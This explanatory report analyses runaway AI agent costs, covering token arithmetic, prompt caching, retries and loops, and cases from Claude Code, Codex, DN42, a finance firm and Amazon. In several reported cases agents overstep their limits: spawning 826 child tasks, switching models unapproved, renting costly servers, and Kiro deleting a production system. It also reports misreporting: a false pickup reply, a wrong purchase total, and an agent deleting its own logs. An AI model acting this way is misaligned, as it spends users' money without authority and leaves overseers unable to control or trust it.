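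The agents' reports were of little use to the people who had to pay or keep the promise, partly because they came too late. Muse described the failed pickup in detail, including its own false reply, but only after the buyer had gone home. If Muse had told Robb about the pickup as soon as it agreed the time, he could have cancelled or gone downstairs. Early reports are even more useful for metered work, because the charges build up gradually. If the agent had told dev112 after the first few of his 1,917 requests that they cost money and whose key was being charged, he could have avoided most of the $453.

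Operator told Fowler about the eggs soon after it bought them, but gave him the wrong total. An agent's report of a purchase therefore needs checking against an independent record, even when it arrives quickly.

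## Why an agent loop can become expensive

Dev112's scripts used 62.2 million tokens across 1,917 requests. An agent working through one long session can use two-thirds as many tokens in 200 requests, because each request repeats everything that came before it.

### The cost of sending everything again

A language model does not store the conversation between requests, so the software has to resend all of it on every pass of the loop. In an example from Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*, one small fix takes five requests, and the fifth includes the text of the other four.

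Suppose each step adds k tokens to the conversation. The first request sends k tokens, the second sends 2k, and the nth sends nk. Over n steps, the total number of input tokens is:

k + 2k + … + nk = k · n(n + 1)/2

If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a little less than an average web page, and the software resends all earlier steps each time, a run of 200 steps sends 40.2 million tokens. At $4 per million tokens, the price of Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's *Pricing*, that costs about $161. Sending each step only once would take 400,000 tokens and cost $1.60.

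The total cost grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run twice as long costs about four times as much. At 400 steps, the same agent would cost $642. Text that is present from the start also raises the cost. Anthropic's browser tool adds about 6,600 tokens of definitions to every request, or about $5 over 200 steps.

These sums ignore the model's output, which makes little difference here. Output costs $20 per million tokens, so even if the model had written all 400,000 tokens itself, the charge would be $8. The sums also ignore caching, which makes a large difference.

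### What caching changes

Prompt caching stores text that the service has already processed, so that sending it again costs less until the cache expires. It works only when a new request begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one. An agent's requests usually do, because the software adds new text to the end of the conversation. For Opus 5.5, the ordinary price is $4 per million tokens. Storing text costs $5 per million tokens for five minutes or $8 for an hour, and reading it back costs $0.20.

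The same 200 steps can therefore cost very different amounts:

| How the service bills the input | Cost of 200 steps |
|---|---|
| No caching | $161 |
| Five-minute cache that never expires during the run | $10 |
| One-hour cache that never expires during the run | $11 |
| Five-minute cache that expires before every step | $201 |
| One-hour cache that expires before every step | $322 |

A working cache cuts the bill by 94 percent. The cost still grows faster than the number of steps because the agent re-reads its whole history each time, though it does so at a twentieth of the price. If the cache keeps expiring, caching costs more than not caching, because the user pays extra to store text and never gets the cheap reads.

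Heavy users depend on cheap cache reads. The newsletter writer prosperinai measured 9,828 of their own requests and found that cache reads made up 2.4 billion tokens, or 98.3 percent of the total. At that volume, losing the cache for even part of a day is expensive.

The most common way to lose the cache is to wait too long between requests. According to Anthropic, the cache in Claude Code lasts an hour for subscribers and five minutes for people who pay through an API key, unless they change the setting. Each request restarts that period. The cache can also expire while the agent is working, even if the user never pauses. Martin (2026) warns in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* that if an agent waits more than five minutes for a slow tool or another agent, it has to store the whole conversation again when the answer arrives.

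Software faults can have the same effect without an obvious sign. For six days in July 2026, a fault in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to model providers, broke caching for some Claude Code users. Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) say in *Incident Report* that the share of text read from the cache fell from about 90 percent to between 25 and 45 percent for the customers who reported the problem. These customers' teams saw their daily spending double or triple for the same usage. The answers were still correct, so the fault was visible only in the cache figures and the bill.

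### What adds steps or raises their price

Some errors, such as a missing password or a service that is down for the night, persist however often an agent retries. According to a freeCodeCamp tutorial on agent loops, the agent rereads all its earlier failures before each retry. If an agent with 200,000 tokens of history retries a command once a minute for eight hours, and each failure adds 1,000 tokens, the input costs about $45 at Opus 5.5's prices with a working cache and about $846 without one.

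A script that starts the agent can retry as well. DevToolsPicks (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Burning Through Bills Overnight* that when Claude Code reaches a usage limit, it prints "You've hit your limit" as ordinary output and returns the exit code that normally signals success. A script that checks for finished work finds none and starts the agent again. DevToolsPicks says each retry uses tokens, but it gives no billing record, and a service has little reason to run the model on a request it refuses. Retries cost more when the agent works for an hour each time before failing at the same point.

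Two agents can keep each other going even if neither has failed. An agent working alone stops when it gives a final reply, but two connected agents may each treat the other's final reply as a new request. This can easily happen when one agent reviews code and another fixes the faults it lists, because each new version starts another review. Since the reviewer's job is to find faults, it will usually find some. YouMind's *I Accidentally Spent 1.5 Million Yen on Claude* describes such a pair, which helped push a company's bill past $10,000 in almost a single day.

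An agent may also start child tasks, which are separate agent runs that may start child tasks of their own. These can save money because each begins with a short history. Without caching, four runs of 50 steps cost about $41 in the example above, compared with $161 for one run of 200 steps. But a child task doesn't have its parent's conversation, so it may have to read the same files again, and its requests add to the total cost.

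The saving disappears if child tasks keep starting more tasks. If every task starts three more for five generations, one request becomes 364 runs. A cached run of 50 steps costs only about $1, but 364 cost about $360, and another generation would bring the total to nearly $1,100. DevToolsPicks describes a similar problem with hooks, small scripts that Claude Code runs whenever the agent uses a tool. If a hook uses a tool that triggers the same hook, the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

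Switching to a more expensive model partway through a run raises the price of the later requests, which are the largest. Without caching, the second half of the 200-step example contains three-quarters of the tokens, so doubling the price at step 100 would raise the total from $161 to $281. With caching, switching adds a further charge because each model has its own cache and the new model must process the entire conversation. Moving from Opus 5.5 to the more expensive Claude Fable 5.2 with 400,000 tokens of history would make the next request cost about $4 instead of 8 cents. Users can trigger this charge unintentionally. For example, Claude Code's opusplan setting changes the model every time the user enters or leaves planning mode.

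The cost of a cloud server is simpler to calculate, since it is the hourly price multiplied by the hours the server runs. An agent that needs a server for a short test might rent one at $10 an hour when one at 50 cents would do. If nobody shuts it down, it costs $7,200 after 30 days, compared with $360 for the smaller one. The charges continue even if the agent does nothing more, so a limit on its steps or tokens would not stop them. Some services avoid this problem by charging only for active time. Anthropic's hosted agents cost 8 cents an hour plus tokens, but the hourly charge pauses while an agent waits for a reply.

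### Why the model does not stop

An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in Google's coding tool Antigravity got stuck in a loop and used up almost all the extra credit its user had bought. Another user replied in the same forum thread, *Antigravity went into a loop and wasted all the tokens I bought*, that their agent had repeated "Done" until they pressed the stop button. This looping looks like a software fault, but an agent that is working properly can also run for far too long.

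Often the task has no defined end, as with a request to improve a codebase. Instructions meant to raise quality can also add work. When Martin's team tested prompts on a customer-support benchmark with Claude Opus 5, "be maximally thorough" led to dozens of unneeded searches, and an instruction to verify twice made the model look up the order again for every refund.

The model also does not normally receive information about the cost of its own use. Anthropic's service sends the software that made the request a count of the tokens used with each response. The total reaches the model only if the developer includes it in the prompt. Even then, the model would need the token price and the amount the user was willing to spend.

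Each step can also look worth its cost. In the cached example, the 200th step costs about 9 cents, excluding output. Paying 9 cents for one more test is reasonable if it might find a fault, and the same is true of the next test. People can miss the total for the same reason. In Kilo's *This Slash Command Was Quietly Costing Me $800 a Day*, a developer traces the spending to a command they had written and used every day. They had been checking the cost of each session, and each one looked reasonable.

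A model can also repeat itself because it has lost part of its history. Anthropic found a fault in Claude Code that kept removing the model's earlier reasoning from its requests. The agent continued with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions, and users noticed repetition and odd tool choices. Removing the text also changed the start of each request, so it no longer matched the cache. Anthropic believes these cache misses are why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

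### The $6,000 Claude Code bill

In May 2026, u/procrastinator_eng posted *I accidentally burned ~$6,000 of Claude usage overnight with one command* on Reddit's Claude forum, describing how they woke up to an email saying that their usage limit was gone. They had used Claude Code's "/loop" command to check their open pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting approval) every 30 minutes, then forgot about it. According to their session logs, the loop ran 46 times in 26 hours on Claude Opus 4.7. Together with a long analytics session they had left open, it came to roughly $6,000 of usage.

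According to the post, the expense came from caching, and the checks themselves cost almost nothing by comparison. Each check ran inside the same conversation, which had grown to about 800,000 tokens by the twentieth hour. The cache expired after five minutes, always before the next check began, so Claude Code had to store the whole conversation again each time at the higher price.

This mechanism is real, and Anthropic warns in its guide that a /loop carries the whole conversation with it every time, but it does not account for a $6,000 bill. Checking every half hour for a day makes 48 checks. If those checks produced the whole bill, each cost $125, or about $156 per million tokens for one rewrite of the context. With the 46 runs in the post, the cost rises to about $130 each.

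Anthropic's *定价*, a Chinese-language edition of its price list from early June 2026, gives a price of $6.25 per million tokens for storing text for five minutes with Opus 4.7. Storing 800,000 tokens once therefore cost $5, and doing so 48 times cost $240, which is 4 percent of the reported sum. That estimate is too high, because the conversation did not begin at 800,000 tokens. If it grew steadily to that size over 46 checks, the formula gives about $118. A request of 900,000 tokens cost the same per token as one of 9,000, so the conversation's length did not raise the rate.

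More activity during each check cannot plausibly explain the gap. Once the conversation was back in the cache, each further request would have cost about 40 cents to read it. A check that looked at some pull requests would have needed 300 of these requests to reach $125, or one every six seconds for the full half hour. If output accounted for the difference instead, the model would have had to write 4.8 million tokens per check.

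The most likely explanation is that u/procrastinator_eng ran more than one loop, as they said in an edit after readers objected. They used Claude on several machines, with loops running in parallel across more than one session, and by "one command" they had meant the /loop command in general. Reaching $6,000 would take about 25 sessions, each rewriting 800,000 tokens 48 times. The post does not give the number or sizes of the sessions, or how much of the money was spent on the analytics session.

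The $6,000 figure may also be wrong. The user says that Opus costs roughly five times as much per output token as the cheaper Claude model Sonnet. On the June price list, Opus costs $25 per million output tokens and Sonnet costs $15. The fivefold difference fits the older Opus 4.1, which costs $75. If the user calculated the $6,000 from session logs at those older prices, the usage was worth about $2,000. The user does not explain the calculation or mention an invoice. Anthropic's dashboard showed only a fraction of the amount, which the user attributed to a reporting delay of several days.

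The five-minute expiry is also uncertain. A one-hour cache would have lasted through each 30-minute gap, and 48 reads of 800,000 tokens each would have cost about $19. The user says the cache used to last an hour. 24 Канал's *Розробник втратив тисячі доларів, залишивши ШІ-помічника працювати на всю ніч*, a Ukrainian news report that draws on the technology site MakeUseOf, says Anthropic shortened the default without announcing it. According to Anthropic's later guide, the cache lasts an hour for subscribers and five minutes for API customers, so the expiry depends on how this user paid, which is unclear from the post.

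The post describes fewer than two checks an hour, all requested by the user, but 24 Канал also makes the case sound like a malfunction, with Claude sending thousands of requests a minute. The evidence supports a much smaller claim than the headline does, namely that forgotten loops in long sessions caused runaway spending, partly because the cache was repeatedly rewritten.

The user mentions corporate security rules, which suggests a work account, but does not say who paid or whether anyone asked for a refund. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. Its guide now recommends starting a fresh session for a loop, which would keep the old conversation out of every check. The user advises telling Claude to stop when all the changes are merged or after three hours. At $5 a check, three hours would have cost about $30 if the model had followed that instruction.

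According to *Claude Code Prompt Caching*, Anthropic has since added a Claude Code feature, announced on October 14, 2026, that replaces a long conversation with a summary after about 54 minutes without activity, shortly before a one-hour cache expires. The feature would not have helped here because it does nothing for five-minute caches, and a loop that runs every half hour never leaves the conversation idle for 54 minutes.

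## Documented runaway bills, from single developers to large companies

The $6,000 figure for the Claude Code bill came from a user, and no invoice supports it. The evidence for some of the larger sums reported in 2026 is no better, while one of the smallest is among the best documented.

### A journalist's Codex loop

Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor, describes his own bill in *AI makes mistakes, too* (2026). He had used OpenAI's Codex desktop app for months at little cost. Then a software glitch erased his chats, so he reinstalled the app and asked Codex to revive what he calls a particularly ambitious project. The agent began reviewing the same data over and over. It was running on a Mac Mini that he accessed remotely, and during two weeks in Europe his connection was too poor to check on it.

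Codex drew on a credit balance that refilled automatically, $5 at a time. On some days it refilled more than 20 times, for over $100. Albergotti noticed the charges on a Sunday in early July, about a month after the glitch. The total was just under $500, or nearly 100 refills.

Each charge was small enough to pass for ordinary use. Albergotti could have limited how often the balance refilled but had "never bothered." A limit of four refills a day would have capped his charges at $20 a day.

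He paid the whole bill. He asked Codex to help him request a refund and relayed messages between it and OpenAI's customer support chatbot, without success. He spoke to a person at OpenAI only after contacting its press office, an approach unlikely to help customers who aren't journalists. He mentions no change to Codex afterwards, and advises readers to limit their own top-ups.

The charges are well supported because Albergotti reported them under his own name and OpenAI had a chance to dispute them. The cause is less certain. Codex told him that the agent had taken his prompt "too literally", although Codex had written the prompt. A model's explanation after the event is weaker evidence than a log, and Albergotti published no record of the session.

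### Five servers for a hobby network

DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise the technology that runs the internet's backbone. On May 9, 2026, an account called JertLinc3522 opened a request on the project's website, introducing itself as a "friendly AI agent" whose user wanted it to join DN42 and index the network. The main first-hand account is Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). Lan Tian takes part in DN42 but did not run the agent, so it is first-hand about the agent's behaviour on the network but not about the operator's finances.

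The operator had given the agent an API key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The agent used it to rent five large servers for the scan. The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours, and the AWS bill came to $6,531.30, or $272 an hour.

The agent needed approval to add a few lines to the registry of DN42, a hobby project, but apparently not to rent servers at $272 an hour. It told DN42's administrators that it could not write code in their repositories "without explicit user permission" and asked them to register its network for it.

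The only limit on AWS use that the agent mentioned was its key's expiry, due the following week. A full week at the same rate would have cost about $45,700, and the charges might have continued after that, since a rented server can keep running after the key that started it expires. A billing alert might not have helped much either. In *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, Wiggers reports warnings that cloud billing data lags about a day behind what agents spend, so the first useful alert could have arrived as the operator was shutting the agent down.

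Other people also tried to make the bill larger. Once the agent had made its plans clear, Lan Tian writes, DN42 participants reached "a silent consensus" to waste its tokens and its AWS money. They tried to run up its charges for outgoing data and directed it to a fake blog designed to fill its context with rubbish. They also asked how long it would take to scan DN42's main range of IPv6 addresses. The range contains 2¹²⁰ addresses, so even at a billion a second the scan would take about 40 billion billion years. The agent seems to have treated this calculation as separate from its actual scanning, so it probably didn't attempt the scan. It is unclear how much the participants added to the $6,531 bill, so the total is not a clean measure of the agent's own mistake.

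The JertLinc3522 account later asked DN42's participants for a refund because the agent, not a human, had made the mistake, but the participants had not billed anyone. AWS reduced the bill to $1,894, or 29 percent of the original. Lan Tian filed the post under "Fun" and used the word "bankrupted" in its title. The reduced bill is painful for a hobby project, but it does not show that anyone went bankrupt.

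### The 826 child tasks

The evidence is much weaker for a $78,000 bill attributed to a single Codex user. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that a developer asked Codex on July 10, 2026, to check the user interface of part of a product. The session was running GPT-5.5 at a medium reasoning setting in a pre-release version of Codex. The agent started 826 child tasks and switched to the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultra mode, without asking the developer to approve either step. Its work spread from the interface to servers, login security, audits and preparations for a release.

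The two changes may have reinforced each other. Willison (2026), who used Ultra a few weeks later to build a game, describes Ultra in *Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)* as the mode in which Sol "makes aggressive use of sub-agents". A task that switches to Ultra is therefore more likely to start further tasks.

The $78,000 is an estimate, and there is no evidence that OpenAI charged it. Cross does not name the user, reproduce an invoice, or report a payment or refund, and no post by the user has surfaced. A customer who had paid would know the exact amount, so the figure more likely comes from multiplying token counts by a price.

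The token counts also suggest that the true value of the usage could be well above or below $78,000. Counters on the user's computer recorded about 147.9 billion tokens for one group of 104 child tasks. If that group accounted for the entire $78,000, the average price was 53 cents per million tokens, which is possible when most of the text comes from a cache. But if the other 722 tasks used tokens at the same rate, the total was about 1.17 trillion and the average price was less than 7 cents per million, a third of what Anthropic charges for cached text with Opus 5.5. Either those 104 tasks were unusually large, or the counters included some tokens more than once, perhaps by adding the parent's history to each child's total.

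Little evidence remains to settle the matter. Cross reports that the agent deleted most of its own logs and that about 2,550 older threads survive only as metadata. The date of discovery is also missing, but the story became public on September 26, eleven weeks after the session.

The developer had no spending limit and no bank alerts, although Codex offered some controls by late July. *The 272K Tripwire* (Vaughan, 2026) shows how users can set a token budget and choose a cheaper default model for child tasks, which are otherwise billed at the parent model's price. Users have to add these settings to a configuration file themselves, and it is unclear whether they would have worked in the developer's pre-release version.

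Cross does not describe any change OpenAI made in response to the case. The article mentions the case alongside OpenAI's September pause in model training, but attributes the pause to other incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### A damaged entry in a ledger

An accounting agent at a financial company ran up a cloud bill of about $50,000 in less than an hour, according to a report by Google Cloud and Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) outlines the case, and Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) adds detail from the same report.

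An unnamed global financial services company asked an AI agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger. The agent could read and change the billing databases. It encountered a corrupted null value (the marker for an empty field), and the tool it used to format records failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 expensive API calls and disrupting live business transactions, with no attacker involved.

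These figures work out to about $3.33 per call and more than four calls a second. The price is plausible for a long prompt sent to an expensive model such as GPT-5.4 Pro. But a model usually needs several seconds to read such a prompt and answer it, so a single loop that waited for each answer could not have made calls that fast. The agent probably made many calls at once, or some of the 15,000 calls went to paid services other than a language model.

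Neither account explains who noticed the problem, how they stopped the agent, whether the company got a refund or what it changed afterwards. The company presumably paid the charges. Because the company is anonymous, outsiders cannot check any of this. Mandiant sells security advice, so it has a reason to publicise such cases, but its consultants are better placed than most commentators to see their clients' records.

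Churchill runs a business that uses unattended agents. He argues that a dashboard or an alert would have been too slow, and recommends a ceiling that software checks before each paid action. In his example, the agent stops at its 200th call, which would have kept the loss below $700. He also thinks the agent should only have been able to propose corrections to the ledger. That would not have saved much money, but it would have protected the live transactions.

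An alert could still have reduced the loss if someone had been ready to act on it. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), an earlier edition of the report, advised security teams to watch for sudden spikes in the ratio of tokens read to tokens written, as a possible sign of an attack. An agent stuck on a bad record might trigger the same alert even without an attack. But the charges were growing by more than $8,000 every ten minutes, so even a short delay in responding would have been expensive.

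### Amazon's three projects

Amazon's overruns built up much more slowly. The Financial Times reported them in the summer of 2026, based on internal discussions at the company. Jacobs summarises the findings in *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*.

The most expensive project used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to match information about authors with product listings. It didn't work, and it cost $1.8 million, which was 860 percent over an implied budget of about $188,000. Nobody noticed the overspending for five months. If the spending was even over that period, the project used up its budget in the first 16 days.

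A project to build a financial auditing tool ran up about $541,000 in unexpected costs. Another, meant to speed up deliveries, added $134,000, and Amazon took more than two weeks to catch the problem.

Amazon bore the cost of all three, about $2.5 million in total, which is less than two minutes of its revenue at more than $180 billion a quarter. Such a sum would be hard to notice in company-wide accounts, so somebody had to be watching each project's budget. One senior employee told the Financial Times that it was "difficult to figure out how much anything [AI related] costs".

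Amazon objected to "cherry-picking small, isolated examples where teams are learning from one another" and presenting them as business as usual. As quoted by Jacobs, Amazon disputed how typical the projects were but not the sums. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, goes further and treats the overrun as confirmed by Amazon. Three projects are weak evidence about a corporate workforce of roughly 300,000, but Amazon's own senior engineers called these mistakes "catastrophically expensive" and contrasted them with errors in conventional software that had been "trivially cheap".

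The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* claims that cost-saving options AWS already sold would have caught the problem. Anthropic's smaller Haiku model costs a third as much as Sonnet, and AWS offers half-price processing for work that can wait. If both discounts had applied in full, the author-matching project would have cost about $300,000, still 60 percent over its budget. Lower prices also wouldn't have revealed the overspending, so the project might have continued for just as long.

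Amazon's engineers are now building automatic limits on AI use and better live tracking of spending. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) also reports that the company has closed an internal leaderboard that ranked staff by their AI use, after employees inflated their token counts to climb it. No source connects the leaderboard to the three projects, but it may have discouraged teams from treating heavy use as a warning sign.

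AWS announced a related product, Amazon Bedrock Gateway, at its annual conference in December. According to Goldstuck's *AWS re:Invent*, it lets a company give each user, group or application a dollar budget, which the service enforces "before a request ever gets to the model". Companies can choose whether reaching the budget stops spending or only sends an alert. A budget set to stop spending would have ended the author-matching project at about $188,000. It would not have limited the DN42 agent's spending on servers, because it covers only requests to models.

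### Agent loops and bulk jobs

The largest project among Amazon's overruns was probably a bulk job, although several headlines attribute the overruns to agents or coding. In a bulk job, ordinary software sends the model items from a list one after another. Unlike in an agent loop, the model doesn't influence how many requests follow. If someone supplies a list of ten million products instead of ten thousand, the bill can be as large as any agent's, even though the model answers each question correctly and then stops.

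| Case | What led to further charges | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Albergotti | The agent kept reviewing the same data | Agent loop |
| DN42 | The agent rented servers that charged by the hour | Agent's purchase, without a loop |
| 826 child tasks | The agent started more agents | Agent loop that multiplied |
| Financial company | The agent retried a failed correction | Agent loop |
| Amazon, author matching | Software probably worked through a list of records | Bulk job |
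| Amazon, auditing tool | Unknown | Unclear |
| Amazon, deliveries | Unknown | Unclear |

Matching authors with products suits a bulk job because it means asking much the same question about each record. The Next Web also describes the project as a misconfigured job. It suggests that such a job can go wrong by sending the same prompt repeatedly or by running on a whole catalogue instead of a sample, but does not establish that either happened at Amazon. The Tom's Hardware headline, *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task*, is misleading because matching author details is not coding.

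Agents may or may not have caused the spending on the other two projects. Coding agents may have run up the $541,000 while building the auditing tool, or the finished tool may have sent too many documents to a model. The delivery project might have used an agent to look for faster routes or a model to process shipping records in bulk.

The distinction affects which safeguard would have worked. A limit on steps or failed attempts can stop an agent that is stuck, as at the financial company, but it would not interrupt a bulk job in which every request succeeds the first time. A trial run on a few hundred records is more useful there, because it shows the cost per record before anyone commits to the full list. A budget that stops the work helps in both cases.

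Some bills result from both an agent's decision to spend and a bulk job run by a script. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, the agent decided to use the paid API, and scripts it wrote then processed the images and videos in bulk.

A budget can also run out without either kind of fault, when staff use a tool more than planned. Uber spent its annual budget for Claude Code in four months and then capped employees' use of AI, according to Axios.

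### Careless users or poor defaults

Albergotti mostly blamed himself. He called his bill "entirely avoidable" and said he gave an unproven technology too much access to his wallet. The user posting as JertLinc3522 blamed only the agent in a refund request. Dev112, whose Codex session spent $453, blamed both himself and the agent.

Carelessness is a plausible explanation for many of these bills. Albergotti left an agent running during a two-week trip. The DN42 operator handed over a key that could rent very large servers, and the developer in the 826-task case used pre-release software on an account without a spending limit. Amazon's author-matching project had a budget, but apparently nobody compared it with the spending for five months.

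Experienced users also made these mistakes, including a technology editor, a global financial company and engineers at a company that sells tools for controlling cloud costs. When people with that much experience leave out the same safeguard, advice to be more careful probably won't prevent the next bill. Companies also market agents as able to work unattended, so it is odd to treat leaving them unattended as misuse.

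Albergotti's case shows how much a default can matter. His refills had no limit unless he set one. OpenAI could have set a default limit of, say, $20 a day and let him raise it. He would have made the same mistakes and the agent would still have looped, but he would have lost far less money.

Dev112's bill is the strongest evidence that carelessness doesn't explain every case. He had set a monthly limit, and OpenAI still billed him for about a third more. Goldstuck quotes Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, as saying that customers had paused promising agent projects because they "don't have a way to be confident about costs". Garman was introducing a product that addresses the problem, so he had reason to emphasise it. His remark is still notable because those customers already had access to AWS's billing tools.

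A fault in Codex may have increased some bills. Cross reports that Codex consumed abnormal amounts of credit in June 2026 and that OpenAI reset users' limits three times while it worked on fixes. Albergotti's trouble began at about the same time. No evidence connects the two, and Cross is a weak source, but Albergotti may have been too quick to excuse the software.

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system, and Kiro chose to delete and recreate it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports a 13-hour interruption that affected Cost Explorer, the service customers use to track their AWS spending. Amazon blamed "user error" because the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It then required a second person to review such access.

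Amazon's new safeguards are compatible with its explanation, though The Decoder finds the two hard to reconcile. An engineer can make a mistake, and the company can still decide that one mistake should not be enough to take down a service. The same reasoning applies to a runaway bill. Albergotti may well have been careless, but a spending limit that was on from the start would have protected him.

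The published cases cannot show how often each explanation applies. A user whose limit stops an agent at $20 has little reason to write about it, so most public accounts come from people who had no limit or whose limit failed.

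## Stories that cannot be traced and what incident counts can show

The most repeated story of a runaway bill is much harder to check than Albergotti's $500. In 2025, four AI agents supposedly cost their developers $47,000 because two of them exchanged messages for eleven days. Newsletters, tutorials and sales pages have retold the story, but they all appear to rely on one post.

### The eleven-day loop

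The engineer Teja Kusireddy published that post, *We Spent $47,000 Running AI Agents in Production*, on Medium. The fullest summary is ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), which credits a company called GetOnStack and does not mention Kusireddy. The team had built four agents with LangChain, a popular toolkit, to help users research market data. One agent asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and neither had a way to end the exchange. This is believable because two connected agents can easily keep prompting each other.

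The sums are less convincing because the weekly API costs do not add up to $47,000. They were $127 in the first week, $891 in the second, $6,240 in the third and $18,400 in the fourth, for a total of $25,658. The remaining $21,342 is unexplained.

Okodi, in *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*, attributes the difference to infrastructure and computing costs that the original did not list separately. But Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, says the whole $47,000 went to model APIs. ZenML also reports that the sturdier infrastructure the team built afterwards cost about $800 a month before any agents ran, a rate at which the missing sum would have covered more than two years.

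An eleven-day loop also does not fit a bill that rose for four weeks. If the loop ran for the last eleven days, it began midway through the third week, so it could not have caused the sevenfold rise between the first week and the second. It could have cost at most $24,640, the total for the third and fourth weeks.

The numbers would fit better if the loop had continued into a fifth week. At the fourth week's daily rate, spending the missing money would have taken about eight more days. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, Data Party THU's condensed repost of the original, is consistent with a longer run because it gives $47,000 as the total at shutdown without dating the shutdown. But according to ZenML, the costs built up over four weeks and the team stopped the loop in the fourth.

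The retellings also differ on how the team found out. In Anhaia's version, the monthly invoice came as a surprise. In RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming*, the team first attributed the rising costs to user growth, then checked a dashboard. In Data Party THU's version, the team watched the bill climb from the first week.

Some writers have added details to the story. Anhaia notes that the original mentions only "four LangChain agents", and that their roles (research, analysis, verification and summary) first appeared when the website Tech Startups retold the story in November 2025. Okodi warns that the roles are illustrative. RapidFlow presents them as fact, and Anhaia himself later describes the verifier asking the analyser to "please clarify section 3.2".

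PolicyLayer's *Runaway Tool Loops* dates the loop to November 2025, which is probably the date of the Tech Startups article. According to ZenML, the team spent six weeks rebuilding its system after the failure. If the original post already described that work, the loop must have ended by about mid-October.

PolicyLayer tried to verify the story. It found several first-person posts that seemed to share an original author, but no named corporate victim or conventional post-mortem, and it marked the case as partly verified. It still considered the dollar figure apparently genuine because the posts were consistent, but copies of one post would agree even if the figure were wrong. Kusireddy's agents may well have looped and cost his team money, but his account is the only support for the $47,000 figure, and his weekly figures add up to just 55 percent of it.

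### A second bill for $47,000

Anyone who searches for the story may also find tianpan.co's *AI Agent Cost Explosions and How We Fixed Them with Quota Governance*, which describes a $47,312.40 bill that had a different cause and so does not confirm the story. A single agent was adding company data to customer records through an outside supplier's API. When the supplier returned an error for records it could not match, the agent retried with slightly different details. The supplier charged about two cents for each of the agent's 2.3 million calls.

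This account is also inconsistent about how long the agent ran. The writer says it ran "for six hours" from a Friday afternoon, but also that it ran through the weekend until an engineer noticed on Sunday morning. To make the reported number of calls, the agent would have needed about 106 calls a second over six hours, or 16 a second over 40 hours. The writer names neither the company nor the supplier, so nobody can ask them which duration is right. The similar totals in the two stories may be a coincidence, but the stories do not support each other.

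### A Bedrock bill with no loop in it

The evidence is better for a $30,141.33 bill from Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to AI models. *Bedrock and a hard place* (Speed, 2026), published in The Register, reported that a reader ran up the charges in April 2026 while using Claude Opus. The reader had set AWS's Cost Anomaly Detection to send an alert if spending was at least $100 and 40 percent above the expected level.

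No alert came because AWS billed for Claude through its Marketplace, which the tool did not cover. Promotional credits paid for the first $8,026.54, and the reader received no notice when the credits ran out, so the first warning was the invoice.

AWS confirmed to The Register that its anomaly detection tool did not cover Marketplace charges, but said that another tool, AWS Budgets, did. On August 19, AWS (2026) closed the gap by extending anomaly detection to Claude and other outside models on Bedrock. The billing problem was therefore real, but the exact sum comes from an unnamed customer, and AWS did not confirm it. Speed does not report a refund.

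Speed's article does not mention an agent loop, and the reader could have been running an agent, a chatbot or a bulk job. PulseAugur nevertheless headlined its summary *AWS Bedrock user hit with $30K bill from Claude AI agent loop*. It says a language model wrote the summary and lists Speed's article as the only source, so the model probably added the loop. Someone counting agent failures from headlines would include this case without any evidence that an agent caused the bill.

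### Half a billion dollars in one sentence

The largest figure comes from Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (May 28, 2026). An unnamed AI consultant told Axios that an unnamed client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit employees' Claude licences. Axios gave the claim one sentence and included no invoice and no comment from the client or Anthropic.

Five days later, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) repeated the claim, now describing the client as a chief financial officer and the spending as accidental. Fortune (2026) repeated it on June 18 and credited Axios. Both outlets are reputable, but neither article cites a second witness. Everything PR's *The $500 Million Prompt* tells readers to treat the figure as "reported, not proven".

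The sum is also very large for employee licences. Everything PR puts Microsoft's costs for Claude Code at $500 to $2,000 per engineer a month. At those rates, a bill of $500 million would require between 250,000 and a million engineers. A smaller company could reach the total only if its staff used far more. That is possible, because Axios also describes firms encouraging employees to use as many tokens as they could, but the size of the sum is a reason to want better evidence than one consultant's remark.

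Even if the story is true, it may not involve a runaway agent. A large workforce could spend $500 million through ordinary use if nobody set limits. nocode.tech's *A Company Just Accidentally Spent $500 Million on Claude in One Month* treats the story as a lesson about agent loops and blames "raw API access", but Axios wrote about employee licences.

A July 2025 claim that an agent spent $16,000 to $50,000 in five hours is weak for a different reason. An invoice has a single total, so a range this wide must be an estimate, probably from a token count. Caching alone could easily account for a threefold difference. No known invoice narrows the range.

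### Why sellers repeat these stories

Many who retell the $47,000 story sell something that would supposedly have prevented it. GetOnStack was recruiting 50 teams for a private trial of its own platform, and ZenML warned that the account was also a product pitch.

| Who tells the $47,000 story | What they say was missing | What they offer |
|---|---|---|
| GetOnStack | Ready-made infrastructure for groups of agents | A platform that provides it |
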